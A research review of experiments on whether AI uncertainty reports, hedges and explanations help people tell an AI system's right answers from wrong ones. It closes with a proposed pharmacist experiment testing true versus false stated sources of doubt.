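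Researchers could show every participant the same chart, the same recommendation and the same 70% confidence, and vary only the stated reason for the doubt. They would then record which check each person made first and how long it took. The registered trial *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*, which runs from September to December 2026, similarly shows all participants identical advice about three photographs and varies only the statement about its accuracy. The experiment on reasons for doubt would also need a group that saw the 70% figure with no reason, since people may favour the same check whatever the report says.

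## Whether uncertainty reports help people catch errors

An uncertainty report can make people accept fewer of an AI system's answers, right and wrong alike, or it can help them tell the wrong answers from the right ones. Only the second effect improves oversight, and a study that measures only overall trust or agreement can't distinguish the two.

### Less trust or better judgement

Suppose three pharmacists each review 100 recommended doses, 80 right and 20 wrong. The first gets no uncertainty report, the second gets one that makes her more cautious about every dose, and the third gets one that helps him pick out the wrong ones.

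| Report | Right doses accepted | Wrong doses accepted | Difference in rates | Errors among doses held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 0 points | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Lowers trust in general | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 0 points | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Picks out errors | 68 of 80 (85%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 60 points | 15 of 27 (56%) |

The second pharmacist stops more errors than the first, but she would have stopped just as many without a report by holding back 40 doses at random. The third holds back fewer doses than the second and stops nearly twice as many errors.

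Poelitz and colleagues call the difference between the two acceptance rates "action discrimination". This measure gives equal weight to accepting an overdose and withholding a correct dose, so researchers also need to report the two rates separately.

### A puzzle with a hidden board

Poelitz and colleagues measured both rates with a puzzle. A person sees a target pattern of four pieces, while an AI system sees 24 similar-looking pieces but not the pattern. The person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral", and the system chooses one and places it. If there are two pink spirals, it may choose the wrong one.

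The researchers showed 210 people in the UK recorded games in which the human player could not see the board. For each move, participants judged how likely it was to be right and how confident the system sounded. They also said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The system had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time.

Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves:

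- the system's original message, which was often vague or just repeated the instruction
- the original message plus a precise description of the piece it had placed
- the message and description, plus a hedge on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which the researchers placed using the answer key
- the message and description, plus a hedge whenever the model's own doubt passed a threshold
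- the original message with the board in view

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| With description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| With description and hedges on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| With description and hedges from the model's doubt | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |
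| Original message and visible board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 points |

People who saw only the original message could not tell right moves from wrong ones. People given a description and well-placed hedges did about as well as people who could see the board. But because nearly two-thirds of the moves were wrong, roughly 46% of the moves accepted by people given the description and hedges were errors.

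Participants rated the interaction smoothest with the original message, even though it was the least useful version. It scored 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the well-placed hedges and 3.0 for the visible board.

### Separating the description from the hedge

The description alone reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and hardly affected acceptance of right ones. The system sounded equally confident with or without it (86 out of 100), because the description expressed no doubt. It let people compare the piece the system had placed with the one they had asked for. An assistant's transcription of a drug chart allows the same kind of comparison.

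Adding hedges on known errors reduced acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points. The evidence for this second step is weaker, because the 16-point gain in action discrimination was significant only under the more lenient of the two corrections for multiple comparisons. Every hedge also marked an error, an advantage no real system could have. Even so, participants accepted 34% of the wrong moves that carried a hedge.

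Of the 42 hedges based on the model's own doubt, 29 (69%) fell on wrong moves. About 64% of randomly placed hedges would have done so, because that was the share of moves that were wrong. People accepted the hedged right moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% when the same moves had only a description. They accepted unhedged wrong moves slightly more often than with the description alone (62% compared with 56%), perhaps because they took the lack of a hedge as reassurance.

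Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. Their figures imply that adding these hedges to the description would stop about four more errors per 100 moves but hold back about seven more right moves. A person who read only the descriptions, and refused one in eight of the moves they would otherwise accept, would stop as many errors and hold back only about half as many right moves. However, the difference in action discrimination between people who saw these hedges and people who saw only the descriptions could be due to chance (*p* = 0.14). The evidence is stronger that hedges based on the model's doubt worked worse than hedges placed using the answer key.

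### Why the model's doubt was a poor guide

Poelitz and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty with a separate prompt that asked for the probability that each of the 24 pieces was the intended one. Across 554 moves by GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, the average probability for the chosen piece was 55%, close to the accuracy of 53%, and the calibration error was 0.15. When they instead used the probabilities the model gave to its choice as it wrote, average confidence was 97% and the calibration error was 0.44.

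The stated probabilities were well calibrated but not useful for deciding where to hedge. Their AUROC was 0.65 over all 554 moves but 0.5, no better than chance, on the harder early games that supplied the moves for the human study.

Using GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the researchers then varied the instructions and the pieces to see what affected the stated doubt. As instructions went from very specific to vague, errors rose from 0% to 77% and the entropy of the stated probabilities rose from 1.9 to 4.0 bits. Adding look-alike pieces raised errors from 19% to 50%, but the entropy barely changed.

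This is because the model often switched to a look-alike instead of dividing its probability among the similar pieces. With pictures, its top choice changed on 38% of turns, and 79% of those changes were to a look-alike, compared with about 15% expected by chance. It then gave the wrong piece almost as high a probability as it had given the right one. The same pattern occurred when typed descriptions replaced the pictures, so misreading the image can't fully explain it. An overseer who relied on this signal would be warned about a vague request but probably not about two items that are easy to confuse.

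The models also rarely produced clarifying questions. With pictures, GPT-4.1 did so on 3.5% of instruction turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5 produced them more often when they were likely to be useful, on 22% of the turns where the system in the original game had chosen the wrong piece and 11% of those where it had chosen the right one.

The newer models' doubt predicted their own errors somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.66 compared with 0.55 for GPT-4.1. The human study used GPT-4.1's doubt, so hedges from a newer model might work better, but they would still raise many false alarms. Hedging whenever doubt was above its median would flag 57–68% of wrong moves but also 41–48% of right ones.

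### When a badly placed hedge still helps

An earlier experiment found that hedges improved people's accuracy even though they contained no information about which answers were wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers that were attributed to a fictional search engine but came from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Two groups saw hedges on a randomly chosen half of the answers. One group's hedges were in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") and the other's were impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

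| Group | Gave the same answer as the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

The first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy, while the effects of impersonal hedges were smaller and not significant. Poelitz and colleagues mistakenly summarise this experiment as showing no gain in accuracy. People who saw no AI answers did best, but the system was wrong half the time, so this is weak evidence about more accurate systems.

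An exploratory analysis looked at right and wrong AI answers separately. In the first-person group, people accepted 56% of wrong answers that had no hedge and 48% of wrong answers that had one. For right answers, acceptance fell only from 92% to 89%.

People can't tell which answers are wrong from randomly placed hedges, so they must have had another way. They were free to look things up, and in the first-person group the share who reported using their own internet search rose from 23% for answers without a hedge to 34% for answers with one. The hedges probably prompted people to check the answers, which let them tell right ones from wrong ones. In the puzzle study, participants could not see the board and got no reply when they asked for an explanation, so a misplaced hedge could do little except make them more suspicious.

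The two studies differ in many other ways, but *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* supports this explanation. Its participants often treated uncertainty as a cue to check rather than a measure of reliability. Some found that marks on individual words guided their attention, while others called them "visual noise".

If hedges work mainly by prompting checks, then naming the source could help by directing people to the right check.

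### Scores and how to display them

Calibrated scores have produced smaller gains. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), 445 people made predictions from census, credit and school records, such as whether a student would pass. Seeing an AI prediction greatly improved accuracy, and adding an uncertainty score improved it slightly further (*p* = 0.049). In a second experiment with 600 people, it made no difference whether the display showed a single value or a range, or whether it used a needle or dots.

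This was close to a best case for the scores, because the researchers used the true answers to confirm that the scores distinguished right predictions from wrong ones. Even so, only 34 of the 600 people in the second experiment were more accurate than the AI predictions they saw. The other 94% would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction.

People had little chance to catch errors in these experiments because they saw only the records that the AI system saw. A pharmacist who can examine the original chart has a better chance. Moghaddam and Alipour also describe a method that combines a person's confidence with the system's. Researchers have proved under what conditions the pair will do better than either alone.

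How the AI's confidence was displayed mattered more in a study of skin cancer screening. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, had 50 people without medical training judge 15 skin images, then see an AI suggestion and decide whether to change their answer. When the AI disagreed with them and its confidence was shown as a percentage, calibrated or not, the level of confidence had no detectable effect on whether they switched. When confidence was shown as a frequency, they switched more often if it was high.

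But the frequency display also changed the numbers. For an image with 72% confidence, it showed that the system would call 72 of 100 similar images benign and be right about 51 of them. If the confidence is calibrated, 72 of the 100 should be benign. Multiplying the confidence by itself makes the gap between scores look wider, turning 72% and 95% into about 52 and 90 in 100. This may be partly why people responded to the display.

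None of the displays significantly reduced how often people switched to wrong suggestions. But the system was wrong on only three images, and the group without a score had 18 chances to make that mistake, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

### Explaining why the system is unsure

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether a reason for doubt helps people catch errors. They asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which it had judged correctly. Participants could use the verdict or ask for more research. All of them saw a certainty score and could open the two documents behind the verdict. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty.

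| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the score | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts, or to how well they distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones. (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* probably reports the same experiment, so the two should not count as separate evidence.)

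Easy access to the documents may have hidden any benefit from explaining the uncertainty. Of the people who saw only the score, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% of those who saw reasons for the uncertainty. The second group judged the verdicts about as well, so the explanations may have saved them some effort.

The experiment also provides little evidence about accurate explanations. Its reasons for uncertainty came from Sun and colleagues' system, CLUE, whose explanations only weakly matched what changed the model's uncertainty. Some were hard to follow, and one participant called the system "very contradictory and confused". The certainty scores could also be confusing because they were calculated from entropy and were not the probability that the verdict was right. For example, the system judged one claim false with 31% certainty, although the more likely of two possible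 verdicts must have a probability of at least 50%.

A robotics study provides evidence that naming a cause can help. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) showed people a simulated robot that had stopped while moving an object in a kitchen, and asked them to identify the cause and choose a remedy. Some participants got no explanation, some learned only what had failed ("Robot could not find the object"), and others also learned why ("because the object is hidden from view"). Some explanations also mentioned the last step that had worked.

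Explanations that gave the cause of a failure improved people's diagnoses more than those that gave only the failed action. People who received them also chose better remedies than people who received no explanation. Explanations that gave both the cause and the last successful step were especially useful for internal faults, which people could not see from outside. The study was small, with 70 people in the analysis and 13 to 15 in each group.

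These participants had just read the cause they then had to identify, so their choice of remedy is better evidence than their diagnosis that the explanations helped. But the robot had already stopped, so everyone knew that something was wrong. By contrast, a pharmacist who sees a plausible dose of 105 milligrams has to notice the problem first. *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) studied how different ways of giving such explanations affect non-experts over four rounds of work with a robot, again after failures had occurred.

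### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests whether people catch more errors when a report gives the true source of doubt than when it gives a false one. An experiment could test this with five groups of pharmacists by varying only the report. Every group would need the same transcriptions, because the puzzle study found that a precise description helps even without a hedge.

| Group | Report when the decimal point is faint |
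|---|---|
| No report | None |
| One score | "70% sure" |
| True source | "70% sure. The decimal point is hard to read." |
| Model-reported source | "70% sure", plus whatever reason the assistant gives |
| False source | "70% sure. I may not know every interaction." |

Comparing the true-source group with the one-score group would show how much a perfect source report could add. The model-reported group would show how much of that benefit today's systems can provide, and the false-source group would show the harm from a wrong source report. If true and false source reports produced the same results, people were probably ignoring them.

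Researchers could plant faults in the charts so that they know the true source of each error. The reports must also appear on charts where the dose is right, such as one with a faint decimal point that the assistant read correctly. Otherwise, the presence of a stated reason would reveal which charts have errors, as happened in the puzzle study, where hedges were placed using the answer key. The set should also include charts on which the assistant is more confident, or the confidence score could not help anyone decide which charts to check.

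Participants would need a clearer photograph, the assistant's working and a drug reference, but not enough time to use all three on every chart. Suppose 40 of the charts have a score of 70%, and 12 of those are wrong, four from each source. With time for one check per chart, a pharmacist who always makes the same kind of check catches four errors. One who checks the source the assistant names catches all 12 if it is always right, eight if it is right for two-thirds of the errors, and none if it is always wrong. Real differences would be smaller, because people don't always follow a report and can spot some errors without a check.

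The researchers should score three outcomes:

- **Errors caught** are wrong doses that the pharmacist replaces with the right one. Doses that the pharmacist only holds back need a separate count, because someone can notice a problem and then correct the wrong thing.
- **Needless interventions** are right doses that the pharmacist changes or holds back. Checking a right dose and then approving it costs only time.
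- **Time** should have the same limit for every group. Otherwise one group could catch more errors simply by working longer.

This experiment would need more people than most of the experiments above. Suppose pharmacists catch half of the 12 errors on average with one report and 60% with another, and that individual ability has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need about 68 people in each group, or 340 in all. Giving each person several kinds of report would reduce the total, but the false-source group should stay separate, since people who discover that some reasons are false may stop trusting the true ones.

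At least one version should also have rarer errors. In the studies by Kim, Warren and Poelitz and their colleagues, the AI systems were wrong at least half the time, which gives people good reason to stay alert. If only 5% of doses were wrong, each pharmacist would have to review 240 charts to encounter 12 errors, and might start approving doses without checking them.
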